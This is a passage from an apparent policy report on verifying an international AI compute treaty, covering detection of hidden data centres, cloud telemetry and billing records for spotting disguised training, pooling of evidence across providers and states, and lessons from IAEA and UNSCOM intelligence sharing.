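These calculations assume that every visit to the right site succeeds and that investigators can trust the meters. A government hiding its own project could falsify the readings or generate power off the grid, a possibility Parshall sets aside. Power monitoring therefore suits a government searching its own territory for private violators. Other members would depend on what they can see from outside, such as large transmission lines. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to places with similar power demands, such as aluminium smelters,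 to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

### Chip sales records

Sales records help most with estimating the total number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

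Chip counts set only a loose limit on what a state could hide. A million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world total is an estimate from financial reports and analysts' figures, because exact sales numbers are often unavailable. An error of 5 percent in that total would also amount to a million chips.

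Knowing who owns AI chips does not reveal which building they are in. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Each company has many buildings, and a government could use one of them for a secret project while every chip remained accounted for.

Sales records would still be useful against a state that buys its chips abroad. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified projects got their chips through traceable channels at some point, and they propose that inspectors check samples of the records. But China also makes its own AI chips, and a government could more easily alter the records of companies under its control. Baker and colleagues would also use records from other suppliers, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. For example, a purchase of large chillers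 by a buyer with no known building to put them in would be worth investigating.

### Informants and intercepted messages

A large training run needs technicians nearby. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). A hidden site of that size would employ people who knew where it was and could guess what it did. By contrast, Parshall estimates that a 16-chip cluster needs a technician about once a year.

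Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 16 chips or more, but satellites only for clusters of 10,000 or more. These ratings are judgements, and the whistleblower rating looks generous for small clusters because, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. An informant may also be mistaken or lying, or may know where a site is but not what it is for.

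Intercepted network traffic would probably reveal little. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a site's traffic with the outside world as modest and intermittent, and think an operator could suppress its distinctive features. Messages between people could reveal more, such as a supplier complaining about an unpaid bill for cooling equipment or an official asking when the chips will arrive. Intelligence services do not publish how often they intercept such messages, so outsiders cannot estimate a detection rate for this source.

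Once analysts suspect a particular place, sensors nearby can pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions. This is one of the few ways to investigate an underground site. Because someone has to put the sensors near the site, analysts can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

### Deliberate concealment

Most of these limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state does try to hide data centres, other members cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They stress that this range is very uncertain. Researchers can test a classifier on known data centres but have no collection of successfully hidden ones to test it on.

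Teague and colleagues considered the unusual possibility of a data centre on the seabed. They found that satellites would probably not detect one in operation but would have a good chance of detecting its construction and maintenance. They think a state would be more likely to choose a disguised or underground site on land, because staff can reach the equipment and construction attracts less attention.

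Construction is also the best time to look for data centres on land. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, which gives satellites many months to photograph the work. But a state could finish building before the treaty took effect, so intelligence services would need to start looking early. They could also search archived images for sites they had missed.

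Tracking new chips would also make the search easier. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if no new chip could reach a hidden site, members would need to search thoroughly only once, at the start.

### The site or the run

Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in their plan. They assume the chips train with 8-bit numbers, a fast format, and run at half their top speed. Reaching the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* would take a thousand times as long. The last column shows when they expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size under the plan.

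| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Registration expected by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | 117 days | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 32 years | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | year 2 |

Below 100,000 chips, the expected dates closely match the time a cluster would need to break the limit. They also show a weakness in the draft, because its treaty text gives members 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, while the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years under the draft's own plan.

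A site with 10,000 chips could start and finish a forbidden run within the 5 days that the draft gives an accused state to clarify a concern. Even with 16-bit numbers and 40 percent of top speed, which would make every run take two and a half times as long, 10,000 chips would need only about three days.

With 1,000 chips, there is slightly more time. If a member waited five days for the clarification and inspectors then gave the required 24 hours' notice, they would arrive before the run ended only if the member had noticed it within its first five or six days. This assumes the council approved the inspection immediately.

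At a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, then, members must detect the site, preferably during construction, because they would catch the training run only by luck. An unregistered cluster already breaks the treaty, so inspectors do not have to arrive while it is training anything. If members found the site after a run, they could still remove the chips, but somebody could already have copied the finished model and taken it elsewhere.

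Under a higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a site with 100,000 chips would need almost four months to reach it, long enough for a clarification, an inspection and some delay. Sites that large are also the easiest to find. The higher limit would be much easier to enforce, but it would permit far more powerful models.

### Why pooling matters

No single source is reliable enough to direct 20 inspections a year. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could house a data centre, and 5 of them contain hidden ones. One member studies satellite images with a method that catches 80 percent of hidden data centres and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings. It flags 4 hidden data centres and about 100 other buildings.

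A second member has a different kind of evidence, such as purchases of cooling equipment. Its method also catches 80 percent but raises false alarms at 5 percent of ordinary buildings. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, comparing the lists gives these results:

| Buildings to inspect | Number flagged | Real sites among them | Time at 20 inspections a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
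| First member's list | 104 | 4 | 5 years |
| Second member's list | 504 | 4 | 25 years |
| Buildings on both lists | 8 | 3 | 5 months |
| Buildings on either list | 600 | 5 | 30 years |

If inspectors chose 20 buildings at random from the first list, they would have a 58 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site in a year. With the pooled list, they could visit all eight buildings and have 12 inspections left. The second member's list removes about 95 of the first member's 100 false alarms, even though it looks almost useless alone. The two members could compare their lists by exchanging addresses, without explaining how they obtained them.

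The short list has a cost, because a site must appear on both lists to get on it. Each hidden site has a 64 percent chance of doing so, and about two of the five escape. Whether 64 percent would deter a government depends on what it hopes to gain. Parshall uses a standard rule from the theory of inspections, by which a rational violator cheats if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

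With a 64 percent chance of detection, a government would still expect to gain from cheating if it valued its secret model at more than about 1.8 times the penalty. Members could use the 12 spare inspections on the strongest cases that appeared on only one list.

Real sources are seldom as independent as those in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. That argument is fair for hidden sites but weaker for false alarms, because a cryptocurrency mine has large cooling units and steady power use, and so could look suspicious in both sources. If half of the first member's 100 false alarms were buildings of this kind, the pooled list would contain about 56 buildings instead of 8, and inspecting them would take nearly three years.

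Before any evidence arrives, the odds that a given building is a hidden data centre are about 1 to 2,000. The first method is 80 times as likely to flag a hidden site as an ordinary building, so its alarm raises the odds to 1 to 25, a probability of about 4 percent. An independent alarm from the second method multiplies the odds by another 16 and raises the probability to 39 percent. If both alarms come from one original source, they are completely dependent, and the second leaves the probability at about 4 percent.

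Now suppose the second report comes from a service that only read the first member's report and passed it on. The service would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so the probability is still 4 percent. A council that counted the second report as new evidence would think its case was about ten times as strong as it was.

Originator control makes this mistake hard to notice, because neither service may be free to explain where its report came from. Services could at least state whether a report rests on their own collection or a partner's, without naming anyone, so that analysts could avoid counting the same evidence twice. That would not help if one informant had spoken to both services and each believed the source was its own.

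## Can cloud and network records expose non-state groups?

Business records are less prone to this kind of double counting, because an invoice or a login record comes from one known company, which can usually confirm it. They also matter more when the suspect is a non-state group, because such groups usually have to rent or buy their chips from companies that keep accounts.

To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, a group would need about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.4 million. Many companies and some criminal networks could afford it, but a cloud provider should notice an order of that size.

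### Where a group could get chips

A group that rents chips from a cloud provider leaves the fullest record, since the provider has a contract, a payment and a log of when each machine was running. A group that buys chips leaves traces with the seller, the shipper, the customs office and a bank. It also needs a building and a power supply, so the methods for finding hidden sites apply to it too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing a region's imports of AI chips with the needs of its declared sites. This might reveal a shipment of several thousand chips, but is unlikely to reveal the hundred that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year.

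A group could also steal access to someone else's account or machines. The provider may then see logins from unfamiliar devices, and the account holder gets a bill for work they didn't order. Small thefts can go unnoticed for a while, but most account holders would notice a $1.4 million charge.

Finally, several people could pool machines over the internet. The machines would have to exchange results, so the companies carrying the traffic could see repeated transfers between the same places. Each participant would also know something about the project, giving investigators more potential witnesses than a single rented cluster would.

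A company that owns its data centre has no outside provider to keep records on it, so authorities would have to rely on the company's own logs or on instruments at the site.

### What a provider sees without reading customer data

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six of the providers. They found that providers already collect most of the useful information, because they need it to send bills and keep machines working.

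| Record | What it can reveal | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, payment details, login addresses, devices | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the work resembles training | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
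| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data, training settings | What the customer is making | No | Not applicable |

The billing record is the most reliable of these and can clear most customers by itself. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the fast 8-bit format, so 10²⁴ FLOP takes at least 139,000 chip-hours. A customer that bought fewer from one provider cannot have done the whole run there. A customer that bought more might have used them to train one large model, train several small ones, or answer users' requests. The provider needs to look at how the machines behaved to tell these apart.

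Customer identity is the least reliable record because a customer can give a false name or rent through a shell company. Banks deal with this through "enhanced due diligence", investigating who really owns a risky customer and sometimes commissioning an intelligence report. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could do the same because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. That is plausible for customers with tens of thousands of chips. But a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require checks on anyone who rented a hundred chips for most of a year, including many universities and start-ups.

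### Telling training from other work

Researchers have tried for several years to identify what a computer is doing from such records. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 study that used data on more than 3,000 jobs at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology computing centre. The study's programs were 95 percent accurate in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, where software and hardware vary more. They also think a 5 percent error rate may be too high if every false alarm goes to a regulator.

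In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* listed deliberately disguised training as a problem that nobody had tested systematically. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs, including ordinary training, disguised training, chatbots, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. None of these readings contains the customer's code or data.

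Rahman and Tajdari's program classified 98.2 percent of 30-second recordings correctly. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. These figures include disguises that the program had learned from. When Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises out of the learning material and tested the program on it, accuracy averaged 95.2 percent. The program did worst against disguises by someone who had studied how it worked, detecting only 43 to 87 percent of them when its learning material had not included that kind.

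A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs many chips working together, and the study's program was better at detecting disguised training that used several chips. It caught at least 99.6 percent of such training, partly because the chips had to communicate. But the largest machine in the study had eight chips, so the result is weak evidence about a cluster of 500.

Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody tampers with the readings. That is reasonable for many cloud customers, who control their programs but not the machine underneath, but not for a state or company that owns the hardware. Some providers also rent out whole machines on which the customer installs the operating system, and for these the provider would do better to rely on power meters and network equipment outside the machine.

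*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) takes this outside approach. Its program first decides whether a job involves AI, and then whether it is training. It detected 94 to 100 percent of undisguised training. Training is easiest to recognise during the update at the end of a step, when the training program changes the model's numbers. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a meter on a whole facility must average each reading over no more than half a second. An ordinary electricity bill therefore can't be used for this, although it shows how much power the customer used.

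Every proposal permits some training, so even a perfect classifier would not find violations by itself. The classifier can only show that a customer's chip-hours went into training. Someone still has to add up those chip-hours, which the customer may have bought from several providers.

### Rules on identifying cloud customers

The US Department of Commerce proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers in January 2024. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, hold their foreign resellers to similar requirements and report large AI training runs. In January 2025, the government rescinded the executive order that called for the rule's provisions on AI, and in March the rule was still only a proposal.

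The United States has since approached the problem through export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, 2025 guidance warned companies that they might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if they knew the chips would be used to train AI models for customers based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

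A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control bureau presented it as a way to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in the embargoed countries or Macau. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

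"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that the United States uses in its chip controls. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule gives large providers a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, as a know-your-customer rule would. But the current rule would miss much of what a treaty would need to find. A group based in Brazil or Switzerland can rent any number of chips without triggering it. A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that work as one network, but it probably does not add up what one customer rents from unrelated providers.

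### One run at four providers

The Brazilian company in the earlier example rents 500 H100s from each of four providers, in Ireland, Japan, Norway and Canada. Together the chips take about 15 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Each provider sees a quarter of the run, or 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

If the law required reports only on jobs above 10²⁴ FLOP, none of the four providers would have anything to report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) recommends examining individual jobs starting at about a hundredth of the legal limit. Here that would be 10²² FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would also begin monitoring. Each quarter of the Brazilian run is 25 times that size, so all four providers would report their part.

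Somebody then has to connect the four reports. In the method that Seferis and Fist propose, each provider compares every job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above any of them counts as possible training. An office that receives reports from all the providers then collects each customer's possible training jobs. It adds together jobs that follow one another, since a customer could stop a run at one provider and continue it at the next, and simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal limit, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

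| Field | One provider's record | The four records together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | A company, perhaps under a different name at each provider | One owner |
| Chips | 500 H100s | 2,000 H100s |
| Dates | 15 days | The same 15 days |
| Estimated computation | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Outside traffic | Large transfers to unfamiliar addresses | The four clusters are exchanging data |

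Training across clusters would generate considerable traffic. If the model has 70 billion adjustable numbers and each cluster sends its changes to the others at two bytes per number, one update is 140 gigabytes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1, a public project that trained a model over the internet, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, each cluster in the example would send about 550 updates, or 77 terabytes. Compression could make this several times smaller. Seferis and Fist point out that an ordinary training run should exchange almost nothing with the outside world, so a job that resembles training and sends this much data is unusual.

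To link the records, the office needs fields that mean the same thing at every provider. A tax number or the identity of the ultimate owner is better than a company name, and a payment account can link two companies that claim to be unrelated. Dates must use one time zone, and providers must estimate FLOP in the same way. Network logs can help even when customers give false identities. If 140 gigabytes left Ireland at 14:00 and the same amount reached Norway a little later, the two jobs may be parts of one larger job. Total volume is a more reliable sign than regular timing, because the interval between updates can vary.

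Seferis and Fist base their case on how training works and have not tested the method on real customer records. They admit it would fail if the parts of a run needed to exchange almost no data. They also assume that fewer than ten providers could host a leading training run, which would make pooling records fairly easy. That assumption fits their example limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, hundreds of smaller companies might have enough chips for a quarter of a run. Each would have to join the scheme, and a non-state group could own one of them.

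### Matching records privately

Providers would not have to show one another their customer lists. Private set intersection is a family of cryptographic methods that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common and little else. In one version, each provider converts every customer's tax number x into a large number H(x). The Irish provider raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the Norwegian provider raises its own to a secret power b, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the secret from the result. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's list. Since the order makes no difference,

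(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

a customer on both lists produces the same final number twice. The other numbers look random. Exchanging plain hashes would be much less safe, because company registers are often public and anyone could hash every entry in the register to see which ones matched.

Related methods could add up the customer's FLOP at all four providers and reveal the total only if it exceeded 10²⁴. The office would then learn about the Brazilian company but not about a hospital that used the same four providers for a small computation.

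These methods don't correct bad records, so they would find no match if the company had registered under four tax numbers. A dishonest provider could also add a rival's suspected customers to its own list to find out whether the rival serves them, so an auditor would have to check the lists. Seferis and Fist suggest a simpler arrangement in which providers report customer identifiers instead of legal names. The office that assigned the identifiers could still look up the names, so customers would have to trust it.

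### Smuggled chips and pooled machines

Cloud records cannot reveal chips that nobody rents out. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about the scale of smuggling. Prosecutions prove that smuggling happens, but not how much of it goes undetected.

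Most of those chips probably went to businesses for ordinary AI work, and no comparable estimate exists for groups hiding from their own governments. Still, a hundred chips is less than a thousandth of the median estimate. The American rule of November 2026 also addresses smuggling. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

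Distributed training would let a group combine small lots of chips from different places, and public projects have used it to train increasingly large models. INTELLECT-1 trained a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers on a trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Training takes about six operations per adjustable number per token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² operations (FLOP). A later project, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72 billion adjustable numbers on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues and a two-thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path*.

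Researchers disagree about how far distributed training can go. The experiments Seferis and Fist reviewed cut communication by a factor of about 500, but they note that these experiments used only four servers with eight chips each, far fewer than a leading developer uses. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) treats it as a serious possibility that developers could train frontier models without a large data centre. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small sites. There is less doubt about a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since doubling the larger of the public projects would be enough to reach it.

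Those projects were easy to find because their organisers announced them and recruited participants openly. The organisers of a secret project would not announce it, and it would have no single cloud provider to report it. Internet companies could see large transfers between the participants, but video services and backups also move terabytes. Network records would therefore help most after an informant or a chip purchase had revealed one participant, whose traffic could lead investigators to the others.

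### What a treaty body could circulate

A treaty body could help national authorities and providers without holding all their records by sending them descriptions of suspicious patterns, such as several medium-sized accounts that open in the same week, rent the same type of chip and exchange large amounts of data. These descriptions would name nobody and need not reveal how anyone discovered the pattern. Providers could first test each description on old records and report how many innocent customers it would have flagged. The treaty body would have to limit who received the descriptions, since violators could learn from them what to avoid.

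Alerts about named groups would be more useful but riskier. An alert might list a group's company numbers, payment accounts and known network addresses, so that providers could say whether they have a matching customer. If the name came from an intelligence service, the service would have to approve the alert under originator control. A provider's employee might also warn the customer. To limit the harm from mistakes, each alert could include a confidence level and an expiry date, after which providers would delete it.

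The treaty body could also pass on requests to preserve records. Providers keep data for as long as their business or the law requires, so detailed network logs may be gone before a foreign court order arrives. Under the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, one member can ask another to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days while the requesting member prepares a formal request to obtain them. In the Brazilian case, a preservation request should go out as soon as one office becomes suspicious, because the run lasts only 15 days. The request would tell the provider which account to preserve but not why.

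### Resolution 1540 as a model

None of this works in a country that does not forbid the activity or regulate its providers. Governments faced a similar problem with weapons of mass destruction after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed in February 2004 to passing on nuclear technology. That April, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which deals with non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

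The resolution forbids states to support such actors in any way. Every state must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons, or from helping or financing others to do so. States must account for and physically protect sensitive materials, and control their own borders and exports. A Security Council committee receives reports on what each state has done. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the duties bind all UN members, including those that never joined the nuclear, chemical or biological weapons treaties.

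An international AI rule could require every state to outlaw private training above the limit, record large chip sales, and make cloud providers identify customers that rent more than a set amount of computing power. It could also require each state to run a contact office that answers foreign requests at any hour. These requirements would help with countries outside the treaty, where a group might otherwise find a willing provider.

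Resolution 1540 is much better at creating laws than at finding violators. States largely report on themselves, and the committee does not investigate or prosecute anyone. The resolution calls on states to cooperate against trafficking but does not oblige them to share intelligence. A treaty would have to add that duty or rely on voluntary exchange. Governments have objected that the Security Council's fifteen members should not make laws for the whole world. Any of the five permanent members could also veto a similar resolution on AI.

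The comparison is also weaker because companies buy AI chips by the million for lawful work, whereas few businesses have a reason to buy highly enriched uranium, so possessing it is itself suspicious. A state could also fulfil every duty on paper while its authorities lacked the staff to check the reports.

### Privacy, trade secrets and false accusations

Ordinary records raise privacy objections because login times, locations and devices can show where a customer's employees are and when they work. A government might also use a treaty request to investigate a critic or a foreign competitor. Heim and colleagues reply that only a few large customers would be scrutinized, and that European data protection law restricts information about people more than information about companies. They propose that providers keep detailed records themselves and give them to a government only when a law or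 court order requires it.

That reply is strongest when the threshold is high. A low threshold would cover many more customers, some so small that their company data is almost personal data. The treaty could set a minimum number of chip-hours below which no member may ask for a customer's records. It could also let the provider's own government refuse a request with no clear connection to prohibited training.

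Customers also have commercial reasons to object. The number of chips a developer rents, and for how long, gives competitors a good idea of its next model's size. Several of the biggest cloud providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI, so sharing records directly between providers could show them what their rivals were training. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, see information-sharing between providers as a key tool for identifying customers that split their purchases among several providers. Sending the records to a public office, or matching them privately, would preserve most of that benefit without revealing customers' plans to competitors.

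False accusations remain a danger even if everyone protects the data well. Suppose the scheme covers 1,000 large customers that do no training and two that are training illegally. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would probably flag both violators and about 31 innocent customers. A customer whose provider suspended its service on this evidence could lose weeks of work and its reputation.

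Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because missing a dangerous run would be worse and because few companies can afford to train leading models. Inspecting 33 customers would be manageable. But an inspection does little harm to the customer only if it stays confidential and the customer's service continues, and a 15-day run leaves little time to arrange either. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare their plans in advance, comparing these with the machine's behaviour, and following up when the result is uncertain. In unclear cases, the provider could ask the customer for an explanation within a day and preserve the records in the meantime. It would pause the job only if the pooled total was near the limit and the customer could not account for it.

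## Would states trust an international body with secrets?

Nobody can order an intelligence service to share a secret with an international body, the way a government can order a cloud provider to hand over billing records. The service will share only if it expects sharing to do more good than harm. Other governments worry that the body might believe a false report, or that its inspectors might be spying for somebody. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has dealt with both problems since the early 1990s. Its record is the best available evidence on how an AI treaty body would fare.

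### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the problem facing a government that supplies intelligence a disclosure dilemma. A government that reveals a rival's violation may win support for sanctions and deter other violators, but it also helps others avoid detection. If it publishes a satellite photograph of a hidden plant, for example, other states may build theirs underground. A government faces this dilemma only if it has both something to gain and something to lose by disclosure. It usually has no wish to reveal an ally's violation, and it loses nothing by publishing evidence from public records.

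In 1962 the United States accepted the drawbacks of disclosure and published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. An early draft of the book by Carnegie and Carson quotes an internal American memo from March 1963, which warned that the Soviets would know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had lied about a secret nuclear weapons programme. It kept quiet, although officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act against the programme.

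Removing the sensitive details seldom solves the problem. Without them, nobody can check the claim or follow it up, and other governments will suspect manipulation because the supplier usually has an interest in the outcome. Hibbs (2012) notes in *Intel Inside* that governments degrade photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. Sharing the full details only with close allies is not enough either. Carnegie and Carson give the example of an American government that trusts Britain and Australia with a raw report but needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's 35-member board.

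Their solution is for a few staff at an international body to receive the secret. Experts compare it with other information, and the body tells its members the conclusion without the sensitive details. The protection does not have to be perfect. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but still shared information because the system kept it from most other governments. In a sample of 106 international organisations, Carnegie and Carson found that almost half had some procedure for handling confidential information.

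### The evidence from nuclear intelligence

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested this idea on the IAEA. They collected new data on the intelligence states had given the agency and examined every case of nuclear proliferation they could identify. They found that when the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The draft of the book describes a before-and-after comparison and says that the end of the Cold War made the agency's reforms politically possible.

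The book version has case studies of 14 countries. Sorting them by the years Carnegie and Carson cover shows how much evidence there is from before and after the reforms.

| Years covered | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Ended by 1991 | Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iraq, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Began before 1991 and ended later | Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Began after 1991 | Syria |

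Only six of the 14 cases provide evidence about the period after the reforms. Two of the six, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA has no general right to look for undeclared plants there. That leaves Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria.

Much else changed in the early 1990s. Governments had just learned that Iraq had deceived the inspectors, the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could ask to inspect undeclared sites, and the United States had less reason to protect Cold War partners. Any of these changes could have increased sharing, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of better protection of secrets. Carnegie and Carson therefore add interviews and archival research and discuss alternative explanations. The archives are particularly useful for showing that officials withheld intelligence for fear of exposing sources.

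The increase in sharing may be larger than the data show, because an agency that keeps secrets well also hides them from researchers. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. It is impressive because more intelligence might be expected to produce more suspicions at first, but it may have happened because fewer governments wanted nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The study makes a good case that states will use a secure channel if they have one, but a weaker case that the channel is why there were fewer hidden plants.

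Even if a secure channel protects its sources, a government may withhold intelligence because it fears the consequences of revealing a violation. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by making the violators look more threatening to their neighbours. An American president who worried that news of a secret Chinese AI project would start a race might keep the evidence from the treaty body.

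Carnegie and Carson also warn that states gain influence by supplying intelligence. Outsiders don't know what a government has withheld, so it can decide who comes under scrutiny by choosing what to share. Carnegie and Carson expect states to report on their rivals and protect their allies. Even if every report were accurate, the overall picture could be misleading, because the body would investigate the rivals of well-informed states much more often than their allies.

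### Iraq and North Korea

Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked the sites and materials that governments had declared. Iraq admitted inspectors to its declared research sites while it ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly in the same area. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, explains that the programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. National intelligence services had missed most of it too. American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing started, and inspectors later found more than 20.

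The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that finding undeclared plants was probably more important than making small improvements in monitoring declared ones. The IAEA was not an intelligence organisation, so its success would depend heavily on whether members shared their intelligence and whether the agency could evaluate it. Over the next two decades, the agency came to rely more on information from others. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), its file on a country may now contain the country's own declarations, inspectors' measurements, commercial satellite images, trade data and intelligence from other members. An AI treaty body that only read meters at declared data centres could miss undeclared ones, as the IAEA could miss undeclared plants before 1991.

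The IAEA soon used the new approach in North Korea. In 1992, samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that North Korea had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite images showed two nearby sites that looked like disguised stores for the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA showed the images to its board in a closed meeting, and the board called on North Korea to accept a special inspection, which is a visit to a site the host has not declared.

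The samples showed that North Korea's declaration was false but not where to look next. Satellite images supplied two locations, without showing what was in them. The Office of Technology Assessment observes that North Korea would almost certainly not have let American officials take the samples. The IAEA could take them because governments generally see it as neutral. To share the images, the United States had to reveal some of its satellites' capabilities to countries that were not its allies.

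The evidence convinced the board, but North Korea refused the special inspection and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspection never took place, which shows that good evidence can persuade a treaty's members without securing access for inspectors.

### Inspectors as cover for spies

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq concealed so much that UNSCOM came to depend on foreign governments for aerial photographs, specialists and listening equipment. Many of its inspectors were on loan from those governments.

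In 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM for its own spying. The commission had cameras at Iraqi sites that sent pictures back by radio, and American technicians had hidden antennas in the relay equipment to pick up Iraqi military communications. Much of what they intercepted had nothing to do with banned weapons, and nobody had told the commission's leaders.

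Iraq had accused the inspectors of espionage for years, often as an excuse to obstruct them, and the revelations made the accusation much easier to believe. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN and not for their home governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them intelligence in return.

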